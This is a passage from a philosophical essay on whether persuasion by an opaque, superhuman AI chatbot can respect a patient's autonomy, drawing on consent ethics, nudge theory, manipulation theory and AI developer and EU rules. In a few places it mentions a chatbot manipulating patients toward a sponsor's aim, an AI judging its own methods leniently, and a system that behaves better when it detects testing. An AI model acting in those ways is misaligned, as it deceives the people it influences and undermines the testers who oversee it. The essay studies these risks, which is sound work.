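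If people's verdicts stopped changing after they were told the strategy, that would be evidence that most people don't find the deeper levels material. It would be weaker evidence about details that were left out or that matter only in combination. It would also come from a persuader that the researchers had built to be explainable. With a superhuman persuader whose choices nobody could explain, the researchers would have to stop after the strategy and could only guess how people would have judged the rest.

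## Whether a better-informed self could endorse on the person's behalf

A guess might be enough, though, because the full-knowledge test depends only on what Ana *would* endorse if she knew everything about the chatbot's methods. If that version of her would approve, the influence respected her autonomy, even if the real Ana could never understand the explanation.

### The traveller who wanted milk

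Philosophers have mostly used the idea of a better-informed self to explain what makes something good for a person. Getting what you want isn't always good for you, because wants can rest on mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing the marriage would be doomed. On a full-information account, what is good for her is what she would want for herself if she knew all the facts.

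In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

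Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want his actual self, Lonnie, to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's position, not what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. The answers can differ because someone who already knows everything has no use for more information, but he may well want his ignorant self to look for some. Applied to the chatbot, the question for an Ana-Plus would be, "If you were Ana again, knowing only what she knows, would you want it to influence you like this?"

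This proposal uses an account of what is good for people to decide how others may treat them, which is a different question. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie, but it doesn't follow that a waiter may trick him into drinking them. Ana-Plus might likewise approve of the conversation only because she knows it prevented a stroke, in which case she would be endorsing the tablets rather than the influence. Hiding the outcome from her would solve this, but she would no longer be fully informed. It would be better to ask her about the method as the chatbot uses it on everyone, including the patients whom the drug doesn't help. Her answer would still be hypothetical, though, and Korsgaard's complaint that nobody gave the real Ana a vote would apply.

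### Whether one mind could know enough

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To judge which of several lives would be best for someone, the informed self must know what each is like, and she may be able to learn some of this only by living them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, her memories will change what the later lives are like. After ten years of fame, for example, she can't experience a quiet village life as someone who never left the village would. If she instead forgets each life before the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she may remember judging the same life differently at different times, with no obvious way to tell which judgment to trust.

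Connie Rosati makes a related argument in her 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, and argues that it takes a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. She claims that an adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

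People may not need perfect appreciation. They choose between cities they have never lived in, imperfectly but not at random. Norlin also points out that these arguments don't apply to a more modest account, in which the informed self knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing. For Ana, that might mean what she could learn in a calm week with her transcript and a pharmacist. This standard is sensible, but it gives up Ana-Plus's supposed advantage, which was that she could understand things the real Ana can't.

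Ana-Plus does have an easier job than Sobel's informed self, since she is judging a conversation and not a whole life. But she has to know both why the chatbot asked about Ana's mother and what the question was like for someone who thought it was simply kind, and nobody can hear the question that way while knowing the reason for it. She could hear it first and learn the reason later, but the reason might change how she remembers it, much as it is hard to remember a dinner as pleasant once you know that your host was after your money. That makes her a less reliable judge of what happened to Ana, though people have the same problem when they judge their own pasts.

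### Whether the order of learning matters

Railton suggests that people can work out what an informed self would want one small change at a time. It is fairly clear that Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him, and a long series of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus. But this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'".

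For beliefs, there is some reason to think that it makes none. A perfect reasoner who learns two facts ends up with the same probabilities whichever comes first, because she has the same evidence either way. Feelings follow no such rule. Suppose that Ana rates the chatbot's methods at 60 out of 100 and endorses anything above 50. Learning that it chose the anniversary of her father's death would halve her rating, whatever it was at the time. Learning how many strokes the chatbot has prevented would add 30 points. If she learns about the anniversary first, her final rating is

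60 ÷ 2 + 30 = 60

and if she learns about the strokes first, it is

(60 + 30) ÷ 2 = 45.

Both Anas know the same two facts, but only one of them endorses the method.

The numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the effect. Six facts about a chatbot can be presented in 720 orders, and the researchers could assign each patient one at random. If the verdicts hardly varied with the order, it would be reasonable to ignore the order for those six facts. The experiment couldn't include facts that no patient can understand, which are the ones that seemed to require Ana-Plus.

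### Why Ana should listen to her

Even if an informed version of Ana could exist and have a settled opinion, Ana might have no reason to care what it was. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) explains how this problem arises. It seems right to discount a desire that rests on a false belief, such as wanting a wrench only because you wrongly think it will do the job. But people also miss out on good things because they lack information, have never been to an opera, have untrained taste, or are too shy to try. Each further correction seems as reasonable as the last, and the corrections eventually lead to an almost godlike observer. Noggle quotes a critic who thinks a person could coherently answer "So what?" to this observer's opinion.

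Rosati's objection is similar. To grasp how much a blunt person hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to feel what the friends feel. If the blunt person lacks that empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

Ana-Plus could be too detached in the same way. She understands exactly how the chatbot influenced a million patients, and she may be so used to its methods that she no longer minds them. If that is why she approves of the question about Ana's mother, Ana, who does mind, can fairly ask why that approval should matter to her.

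Railton has a good reply for cases like Lonnie's. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. The imaginary adviser is only a way of finding those facts, so it doesn't matter whether Lonnie would like him. Railton also thinks people do care about such advice. Someone who became vividly convinced that she would reject a desire if she knew more would presumably take this as a reason not to act on it.

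The reply works less well for methods of persuasion. Almost any version of Lonnie would want to stop being ill, but whether a question took advantage of Ana depends partly on what she cares about, and becoming Ana-Plus may change that. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) makes this point with the example of David, a traveller staying near a music festival. An informed David might love music and want the real David to go. But if the real David has no feeling for music, it is hard to see why the informed David's wish gives him a reason to go.

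One remedy is to require the adviser to respect the person's ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting personal ideals as part of what motivates someone. If Ana wants to be a person who decides on evidence rather than out of grief, Ana-Plus would have to take that ideal into account, even if she no longer shared it. Another remedy is to ask how Ana could come to accept the verdict. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes standards whose authority a person could come to recognise through her own deliberation from those whose authority she could not. Ana could probably come to accept, after an evening's thought, that a reminder of her father was fair or unfair, but she couldn't reach a verdict that makes sense only to someone who has followed a million conversations.

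### An influence that would not work on her

If Ana-Plus can follow the chatbot's strategy move by move, the strategy would probably fail on her, because she would anticipate the question about her mother and know its purpose. She would therefore be approving a method that couldn't influence her. If her role were to show how the real Ana responds when she knows what is going on, she couldn't fill it.

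The better-informed self's endorsement can still count, even if the method wouldn't work on her, when she is acting as an adviser to the actual self. A sober woman can ask her friends to hide her car keys if she gets drunk and pretend not to know where they are. The trick wouldn't fool her now, but her permission counts because she is deciding how they should treat her when it would. Railton similarly asks what the informed self would want if she were back in the actual self's position, where the method would work on her again.

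The sober woman has two advantages over Ana-Plus, however. She actually gives permission, which Ana-Plus can't do because she doesn't exist, and she knows from experience what she is like when drunk. Ana-Plus might also advise the health service not to explain its methods if Ana would refuse a helpful drug once she understood them. Her approval would then depend on keeping Ana ignorant, which is odd because the test began as a requirement that people be informed.

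Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self can reasonably want you to want something only if wanting it wouldn't be irrational for you and there is some particular way you could rationally come to want it. What the informed self could reliably convey to you therefore limits what it can reasonably want for you.

Shemmer is writing about well-being, but the restriction matters for persuasion because it concerns how someone acquires a desire. Ana could rationally come to want the tablets because of the stroke figures, and Ana-Plus could pass these on. But if the question about her mother worked only by making Ana trust whoever was listening, it gave her no reason Ana-Plus could pass on for taking the tablets. Ana-Plus could still recommend the drug, but she would have no such basis for recommending that Ana be persuaded that way. This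 test is more attractive than the original, but if only what Ana-Plus could convey to Ana counts, her superhuman understanding no longer makes up for what Ana can't understand.

### More than one informed Ana

All of this assumes that there is one Ana-Plus to consult, which Carlsmith (2021) doubts in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines "galaxy Joe", an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that the original Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The original Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

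Much smaller improvements raise the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the book as brainwashing, while its readers think it opened their eyes. This leaves open whether an altruist must have read it to count as fully informed.

Answering this requires knowing which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate and which are manipulation, which is what the full-knowledge test was meant to settle. Under the test, we judge an influence on Ana by whether an informed Ana would endorse it, but we need a separate standard of legitimate influence to determine which informed Ana to ask. This problem would arise even if nobody were trying to persuade her, so it is different from the worry that a persuader could produce its own endorsement.

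Ana could choose the procedure herself, by saying what kind of improvement she trusts. Carlsmith objects that people's present views about this may conflict or be mistaken. She could instead leave the choice to her improved self, but a procedure can too easily produce a person who approves of it, as brainwashing may well do. A second group of improved Anas could check the first, and a third could check the second, but there is no obvious place to stop.

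The different routes might partly agree. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. Similarly, nearly every informed Ana would presumably object to a chatbot that invented its stroke figures, and few would object to one that reported them honestly. But the real Ana can judge these cases without help. The informed Anas are more likely to disagree about cases where she would benefit from advice, such as the question about her mother.

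Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are only candidate advisers, and that the actual person still has to choose which of them to listen to, if any. If so, no Ana-Plus can endorse anything on Ana's behalf. The real Ana can at most weigh an informed self's opinion, and to do that she has to be told what it is.

### Who predicts the verdict

Nobody can ask Ana-Plus, so someone has to predict what she would say. Zhuang's example shows why this is difficult. An observer could predict an informed David's wishes from what he likes now, but this method would fail for people who would love music but have never heard it. The observer could instead predict what David would come to like, but that may have little to do with the David who has to decide about the festival. Railton adds that informing people may change the wishes one is trying to measure.

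The chatbot may be the best predictor of what Ana-Plus would endorse. A skilled persuader already has to predict how Ana will react, and it may know more about her and its own methods than anyone else. But if the health service told it to use only methods that an informed patient would endorse, the chatbot would be judging its own methods, and its operator would want them to pass.

Even an honest and fairly accurate predictor could pass many methods that Ana-Plus would reject. Suppose that 100 methods would work on Ana, and that Ana-Plus would endorse 20 of them and reject 80. A predictor that judged 90 per cent of each group correctly would pass 18 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. So Ana-Plus would reject 8 of the 26 methods it passed, or 31 per cent. If the chatbot then used the most persuasive of the 26, and the methods Ana-Plus would reject tended to be more persuasive, the chance of it using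 one of them on Ana would be higher than 31 per cent.

An independent predictor would have less reason to lean towards approval, but it would have to understand the chatbot well enough to know what Ana-Plus was judging. Testers could check how accurately it predicts people's judgments when they become slightly better informed. For example, it could predict how 500 patients would judge the chatbot after a day with their transcripts and a pharmacist, and testers could then give the patients that day and compare their judgments with the predictions. A good record would be a reason to trust its predictions about an Ana who knows a little more than she does now, but a much weaker reason to trust its predictions about an Ana who understands what no human ever has, because testers could never check those.

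## Whether partial understanding can be enough

If nobody can reliably endorse the chatbot's methods on Ana's behalf, she has to do it herself, and she will only ever understand part of them. According to the argument against superhuman persuaders, partial understanding isn't enough, because nobody can endorse what they cannot fully understand. Medicine is a good test of this premise, since patients agree every day to treatments whose workings they barely understand.

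### What patients have to understand

Many patients consent without understanding the basics of what they are agreeing to. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* describes a survey of Americans taking part in cancer trials. Twenty-nine per cent wrongly agreed that research had already proven the treatment in their trial to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. Nearly two-thirds didn't recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires full understanding, the researchers had no right to treat most of these people, yet findings like this have caused little outcry.

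Faden and Beauchamp, who co-wrote the 1986 history of informed consent, would find such results worrying. They hold that a patient who consents is authorising something, and that she does so autonomously only if she substantially understands the treatment, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, no matter who explained them to her. Manson and O'Neill, in a 2007 book, treat consent as communication that succeeds when the patient understands what the doctor must disclose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, they see consent mainly as a protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. For that purpose a patient needs to know a good deal about the treatment, but far from everything.

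Millum and Bromwich separate what doctors must disclose from what patients must understand. The patient must understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be agreeing to. The doctor must disclose much more, namely anything the doctor knows, has reason to think is relevant to the decision, and believes the patient would reasonably expect to hear.

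They defend the split with a pair of cases. A researcher asks a volunteer to try a drug that has four risks. In one version, the researcher knows about two, discloses both and adds that there may be others. In the other, the researcher knows about three but discloses only the same two, with the same warning. The volunteer understands exactly as much in both versions, but the consent seems valid only when the researcher disclosed every known risk. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure prevents the researcher from controlling the volunteer's decision by choosing what the volunteer gets to consider, and that producing understanding is not its main purpose.

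If Millum and Bromwich are right, opacity is a much smaller problem than secrecy. A health service that doesn't know why its chatbot asked about Ana's mother isn't controlling Ana by failing to explain the question. But if the service has tested the question, knows that it raises agreement by 60 in a thousand and doesn't tell her, it may well be controlling her. This gives the service an awkward reason not to run the test, though Millum and Bromwich regard negligent ignorance as a separate fault from controlling somebody's decision.

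Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, agrees that shared ignorance can be innocent. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone knew the danger, broke no duty by not mentioning it, while a researcher in 2000 would have. But Dougherty thinks that some ignorance spoils consent even when nobody is to blame for it. In one example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee immediately carries a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee before they arrive. The medic and the refugee share no language, so the medic gestures and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Although the medic has done everything possible to explain, the thumbs-up doesn't authorise the move, because the refugee knows nothing about the risk of paralysis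 or the engineers.

A persuader that could not explain its methods to Ana would be in the medic's position, and its inability to explain them would not make up for what she didn't understand. But the refugee's ignorance is unusually serious, because the refugee doesn't know that there is a major risk or that there are alternatives. Dougherty thinks people can take responsibility for not understanding lesser things. A patient may not understand what a side effect is but still know that it is likely and minor. Similarly, Ana could accept that the chatbot will influence her in ways she can't follow, provided somebody can tell her roughly how often this leads people to decisions they regret and how serious those decisions are.

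Saying no takes less understanding than saying yes. If the refugee had given a thumbs-down, the medic would have found it harder to justify the move, even though the refugee would have been just as ignorant. Doctors likewise may not strap a patient to the bed when he refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding. So if Ana objects to the chatbot's methods after misreading half the explanation, her objection still carries some weight, even though the same misreading would undermine her endorsement.

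As a claim about consent, then, premise 2 is false if it requires full understanding, but much more plausible if it requires understanding only what matters most.

### Why persuasion is not like anaesthesia

People seem able to soberly endorse general anaesthesia without understanding it, because they consent before the drug affects their judgement. Persuasion acts on the judgement itself, so someone asked to endorse a chatbot's methods after the conversation will answer with a mind that the chatbot has already influenced.

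One of Dougherty's other cases is a better comparison. A doctor gives an anxious patient a sedative known to cloud people's thinking and make them less concerned about risks. While sedated, the patient agrees to an operation. This consent is invalid, and more facts about the operation wouldn't make it valid. The obvious precaution is to ask before giving the sedative, and the health service could similarly ask Ana before the chatbot starts trying to persuade her.

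The evidence is different too. Patients can trust anaesthetists without understanding anaesthesia because hospitals can count how many people wake up. If a health service reports that 95 per cent of patients were glad they had talked to its chatbot, the chatbot may have produced that feeling. Strokes and falls are better evidence because they can be counted without relying on patients' opinions. But they show whether patients made good decisions about the drug, not whether the chatbot influenced them fairly.

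The comparison with anaesthesia may also hold persuaders to too strict a standard. A doctor needs permission to put Ana to sleep but not to tell her that she is wrong about her tablets. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that examining a man's testicles for cancer without his consent is a serious wrong, whereas looking at a mole on his cheek from across the desk may not require consent. Applying the rules for anaesthesia to a chatbot assumes that its persuasion is the kind of intrusion that needs permission.

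### Every detail that would change her verdict

One way to repair premise 2 is to require that Ana understand every material detail, so that she can ignore the rest. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) supports this with an example. You let someone dye your hair chestnut brown, but they knowingly use pink dye. You agreed to have your hair dyed, but not pink. The colour was a deal breaker, a feature that would have made you unwilling to go ahead at all. A feature that is merely undesirable is not a deal breaker. Someone who strikes up a conversation by pretending to admire a stranger's umbrella has lied, but knowing the truth would rarely have changed what the stranger later agreed to.

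The payment was a deal breaker for Ana if she would have closed the chat on learning that the drug's manufacturer was paying for it. In that case, she agreed to talk to a chatbot, but not to one sponsored by the manufacturer.

The radium enema seems to be a counterexample, because the patient in 1900 gave valid consent without knowing about a danger that would have led almost anybody to refuse. A defender can answer that valid consent doesn't imply approval. The patient has no complaint against the researcher, but would hardly approve of the treatment after learning what radium does. Since the full-knowledge test depends on approval, details that nobody has discovered can affect its result.

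This answer makes the standard very hard to apply to a superhuman persuader, since nobody could be sure that no material detail was left to discover. Suppose an explanation omits twenty details, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being material. The chance that at least one of them is material is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

Ana could still endorse the method provisionally, as people do with their doctors and friends. She would approve of everything she has heard so far and reconsider if she heard something worse. That is sensible, but it does not meet the standard.

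### Knowing the aim and the limits

Ana may not need the details if she knows that they will stay within certain bounds. In another of Dougherty's examples, Taylor asks permission to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. Cameron has no idea what is coming but still seems to have consented to it. If Taylor then throws a punch, Cameron can fairly complain that this was not what they had agreed to. The consent covered a range of acts, and both knew roughly where the range ended.

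The health service could state the limits more precisely. It could tell Ana that the chatbot is meant to prevent strokes, that it will say only what is true, that it will never bring up a relative's death, and that it will drop the subject for a month if she says no. She could endorse the whole policy with a clear head before the first message, as a patient agrees to anaesthesia.

Limits work less well for methods nobody has thought of. Dougherty imagines that the surprise is a gentle stroke of a tendon in Cameron's forearm, which makes the fingers curl, and that Cameron never knew this was possible. Dougherty finds it hard to say whether Cameron has consented to this. A chatbot that finds an unknown regularity in how people make decisions would raise the same doubt, even if it kept every promise on the list.

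Agreeing in advance also differs from staying in control, as Schmidt (2017) explains in *The Power to Nudge*. Someone who wants to eat less sugar gives the key to the candy cabinet to a partner, who agrees to return it at 24 hours' notice. The partner then interferes with what the person eats but doesn't impose anything, because the person can end the arrangement. Schmidt calls it *alien control* when someone has power over a person's life and the person does not control that power. Consent that the person could not withdraw would not prevent this.

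The candy arrangement works because holding the key doesn't help the partner talk the person out of wanting it back. Ana can dismiss her chatbot whenever she likes, but a sufficiently good persuader could keep her from ever wanting to. Her right to stop would therefore need to work without requiring her to resist the chatbot. For example, her permission could expire every three months unless she renewed it after a week without messages from it.

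### Being able to notice and refuse

Someone who can spot an unwelcome influence and refuse it may not need much of an explanation. Bovens required that a watchful person be able to recognise each nudge, but didn't specify how watchful. Ivanković and Engelen (2019) try to specify this in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*. They reject limiting governments to nudges that even inattentive people notice, because that would rule out many useful ones. Training everybody to detect every influence would be exhausting, and it wouldn't always work, since even careful thinkers remain susceptible to the way survival figures are framed. Having experts blow the whistle would leave ordinary people dependent on those experts.

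Ivanković and Engelen propose instead that people should be able to become watchful when they need to. This requires basic education about biases, a public register of the nudges a government uses and their goals, and democratic approval of those goals. People could then go through most of the day without paying attention, which they have good reason to want, and look more closely when something steers them where they don't want to go.

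Ana may not feel that anything is wrong. Ivanković and Engelen expect people with strong, settled goals to notice a nudge that conflicts with those goals. But if the chatbot changes what Ana wants as they talk, there may be no conflict left for her to notice. Ivanković and Engelen also think that noticing an influence only after it has worked isn't good enough for weighty decisions such as buying a house, even if the influence occurs just once. Choosing a drug that Ana may take for years is probably also a weighty decision.

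Patients could share the work of monitoring the chatbot. Schmidt argues that citizens can control a power without constantly exercising that control, just as a rider can leave the reins slack while the horse is going the right way. He also points out that few people could explain car safety regulations or the European Union's farm policy, which also affect their choices, and that most nudges are easier to understand. His argument is persuasive for nudges such as the arrangement of food on cafeteria shelves. A public register could similarly list a chatbot's aim, instructions and usual strategies, but not the choices it makes afresh for each patient. Most patients might also vote to allow appeals to grief that Ana would reject.

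All of this assumes that people can't easily resist what they can't easily notice, which De Marco and Douglas (2023) dispute in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. In their example, the head of a company has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level and tells nobody why. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. Liliana feels tempted, reminds herself of her diet and walks on. Both resist the placement without much trouble, though neither knows that it affects people's choices or that anyone intended it to.

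De Marco and Douglas add that disclosure can make a nudge harder to resist. When an employer explains that it enrols people in a pension by default to increase their savings, some employees will take this as good advice and stay enrolled. So a person doesn't need to understand a method to be able to refuse it, and understanding it may not make them more likely to refuse.

Jacob and Liliana have an advantage over Ana, however, because they resist by relying on goals that the snacks don't affect, whereas the chatbot works on the same fear that made Ana refuse the drug. It is also unclear whether influence should be easy to resist, since a mathematical proof is hard to resist once you have followed it, and this isn't a flaw in the proof.

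Ana needs to be able to resist when she *should*. Testers could have the chatbot recommend the drug to 100 volunteers whose medical histories make it suitable for them and 100 whose histories make it dangerous. If 80 of the people it suits agree to take it and only 10 of the people it would harm do, the volunteers are resisting when they should. If 75 of the people it would harm also agree, they aren't, even though all of them were free to close the chat.

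### Choosing means that reveal reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk would look at how the persuader chooses its methods, rather than at what the persuaded person can detect. His *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) starts by criticising the view of Susser and colleagues that manipulation is hidden influence. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel terribly guilty, and she cancels. Mike seems to have manipulated her, although he did it openly.

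Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride does the same thing whether or not the customer notices, but on Susser and colleagues' account he manipulates only customers who don't notice. Klenk worries that this makes avoiding manipulation the victim's job, and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman still *attempted* manipulation, just as a failed burglar attempted burglary. This reply works for the salesman but not for the case of Janice, who saw exactly what her father was doing and gave in anyway.

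Applying the account to AI raises a further problem. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden. It might be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If it were the last, every unlabelled message from a language model that influenced someone would count as manipulation.

In Klenk's view, manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose their means without caring whether these show the person any reason to do so. This doesn't require bad intentions. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, applies this view to YouTube's "watch next" system, which selects videos for a goal such as keeping people watching, whether or not its choices show them any reason to watch. He thinks a politician also manipulates voters if she gives them rational arguments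 only because she has worked out that this is the best way to win.

A chatbot trained only to get agreement is in much the same position as that politician, even if everything it tells Ana is true. If it had been trained to show her the considerations relevant to her decision, it might have sent her the same messages without manipulating her. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often have to influence small children without giving reasons. So on his account, the chatbot manipulated Ana but may not have wronged her.

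If Klenk is right, Ana doesn't need to understand the method to be safe from manipulation, because whether she is manipulated depends only on why the persuader uses it. This view is attractive when applied to superhuman persuaders, because a system might be far better than any human at finding the example that makes a risk clear to a particular person, and that person could benefit without knowing how the system found it.

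Someone still has to check what the system is choosing its messages for. Klenk admits that this is difficult and suggests comparing the means a persuader used with the means it would have used if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Testers would learn little from most conversations, because the most informative message would also be the most persuasive. Suppose this is true of 800 out of 1,000 practice conversations, and the chatbot sends that message every time. In the other 200, it sends the more informative message 30 times and the more persuasive one 170 times. It has then sent the most informative message in 83 per cent of all conversations, but in only 15 per cent of those where it had to choose between the two.

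The testers would also have to agree on which message was more informative, and a capable system might detect that it was being tested and behave better than it does with patients. Klenk's approach spares Ana from having to understand the chatbot, but someone else must then do much of that work.

### Where the verdicts differ

These four standards can be compared on the same four cases. In the first, a good therapist's client knows what the sessions are for but couldn't explain why a particular silence made her talk. The second is Mike's guilt trip. In the third and fourth, Ana's chatbot makes only true and relevant claims but puts them in an order optimised for her. It acts for the health service alone in the third case and has an undisclosed sponsor in the fourth.

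| | She understands every material detail | She knows the aim and the limits | She can notice and resist | The means are chosen to reveal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good therapist | Probably | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the therapist is helping her see things for herself |
| Open guilt trip | Yes | She knows the aim, but there are no agreed limits | She notices but finds it hard to resist | No, according to Klenk |
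| Ana's chatbot, optimised order | Only if she knows about the ordering | Yes, if the health service tells her both | She can refuse but can't detect the ordering | Depends on what the order is optimised for |
| The same chatbot, undisclosed sponsor | No | No | She can refuse but can't detect the sponsor | Same as without the sponsor |

The therapist does reasonably well on all four, yet the client couldn't fully understand the therapist's methods. Requiring full understanding would therefore rule out good therapy as well as chatbots, which counts against the requirement.

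Janice's understanding of everything material about the guilt trip lets her judge it but doesn't make it acceptable, and she may well conclude that her father, Mike, treated her badly. Klenk can call it manipulation without asking her. But his verdict is less obvious than it looks, because in Barnhill's story Mike believes that Janice *ought* to feel guilty for worrying her parents. If their fear is a reason for her to stay at home, Mike did draw her attention to a reason, though heavy-handedly. To count him as a manipulator, Klenk has to add that Mike would have said the same things even if they had revealed no reason.

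When the chatbot optimises the order of its claims, what it optimises for matters more than the order itself. It might start with the stroke figures because people like Ana then follow the rest more easily, or because they then give in sooner. Ana couldn't tell which from the transcript. If the health service knew, it could tell her in one sentence, and for many patients this information would probably be material.

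The standards differ most clearly over the sponsor. If the chatbot would have said the same things without a sponsor, the sponsor makes it no harder for Ana to refuse, so a standard based only on resistance gives no new reason to object. Klenk's definition has the same gap, because a manufacturer could sincerely want its chatbot to show patients the real reasons for taking its drug. Yet many patients would most want to know about the sponsor. The Declaration of Helsinki, which Millum and Bromwich quote, already requires medical researchers to tell participants about sources of funding and possible conflicts of interest.

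Knowing the aim therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, because a health service with no sponsor and an excellent aim could still exploit Ana's grief. A defensible minimum would be that Ana knows the aim and the limits before the conversation, can withdraw without out-arguing the chatbot, and has good reason to trust whoever checks how it chooses its messages. She could have all of this without understanding the mechanism.

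### What developers and the law ask for

In their work on nudges, De Marco and Douglas distinguish between being willing to disclose an influence, actually disclosing it, making it easy for people to become aware of it, and people being aware of it. These distinctions are useful for comparing existing rules. Comprehension would be a further step, since Ana could be aware that the chatbot was choosing its words to persuade her and still not understand how.

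Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. It includes a rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The rule requires willingness to disclose, but De Marco and Douglas point out that willingness alone does little to make the person aware of the influence, since nobody has to tell her anything. The rule also works only as far as the model can recognise its own methods, which models often describe wrongly. It could catch a deliberate plan to exploit Ana's grief, but it would probably miss a habit that training had produced and the model couldn't report.

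The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, has addressed manipulation more directly. Versions published in 2025 prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and listed psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as forms of steering. Such a rule forbids the chatbot from hiding relevant facts to steer Ana, but doesn't require that she understand how it chose its words. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which include honesty and transparency as well as human agency.

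*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion as having transparent goals, offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and letting the person reflect. Under this definition, the person has to be able to see the goal and weigh the evidence, but doesn't have to understand how the persuader selected it. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Ana's chatbot with the undisclosed sponsor wouldn't count as rational persuasion, because its goals aren't transparent. It might not count as manipulation either, if nobody deliberately set out to weaken her reasoning.

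The same researchers measured manipulation in experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal in every conversation, and in some it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A health service's chatbot might therefore stay nearly as influential after being trained to avoid every tactic on a list, even if the training reduced what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, the wrong done by the way the influence works.

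European law restricts AI persuasion mainly according to its results. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Awareness matters for subliminal techniques, but a manipulative technique can be banned even if the person notices it. The article doesn't require anyone to disclose or explain a method. Ana's conversation would almost certainly be legal under it, because the drug will probably do her good.

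None of these rules requires a person to understand the method for the influence to be legitimate. The Declaration of Helsinki comes closer, since it requires researchers to inform participants about a study's aims and methods and to make sure they have understood. If the health service enrolled Ana in a study of whether questions about parents make patients more likely to accept treatment, it would have to give her that explanation. If it then built a question that worked into its everyday chatbot, neither Article 5 nor the developers' documents would clearly entitle her to an explanation.
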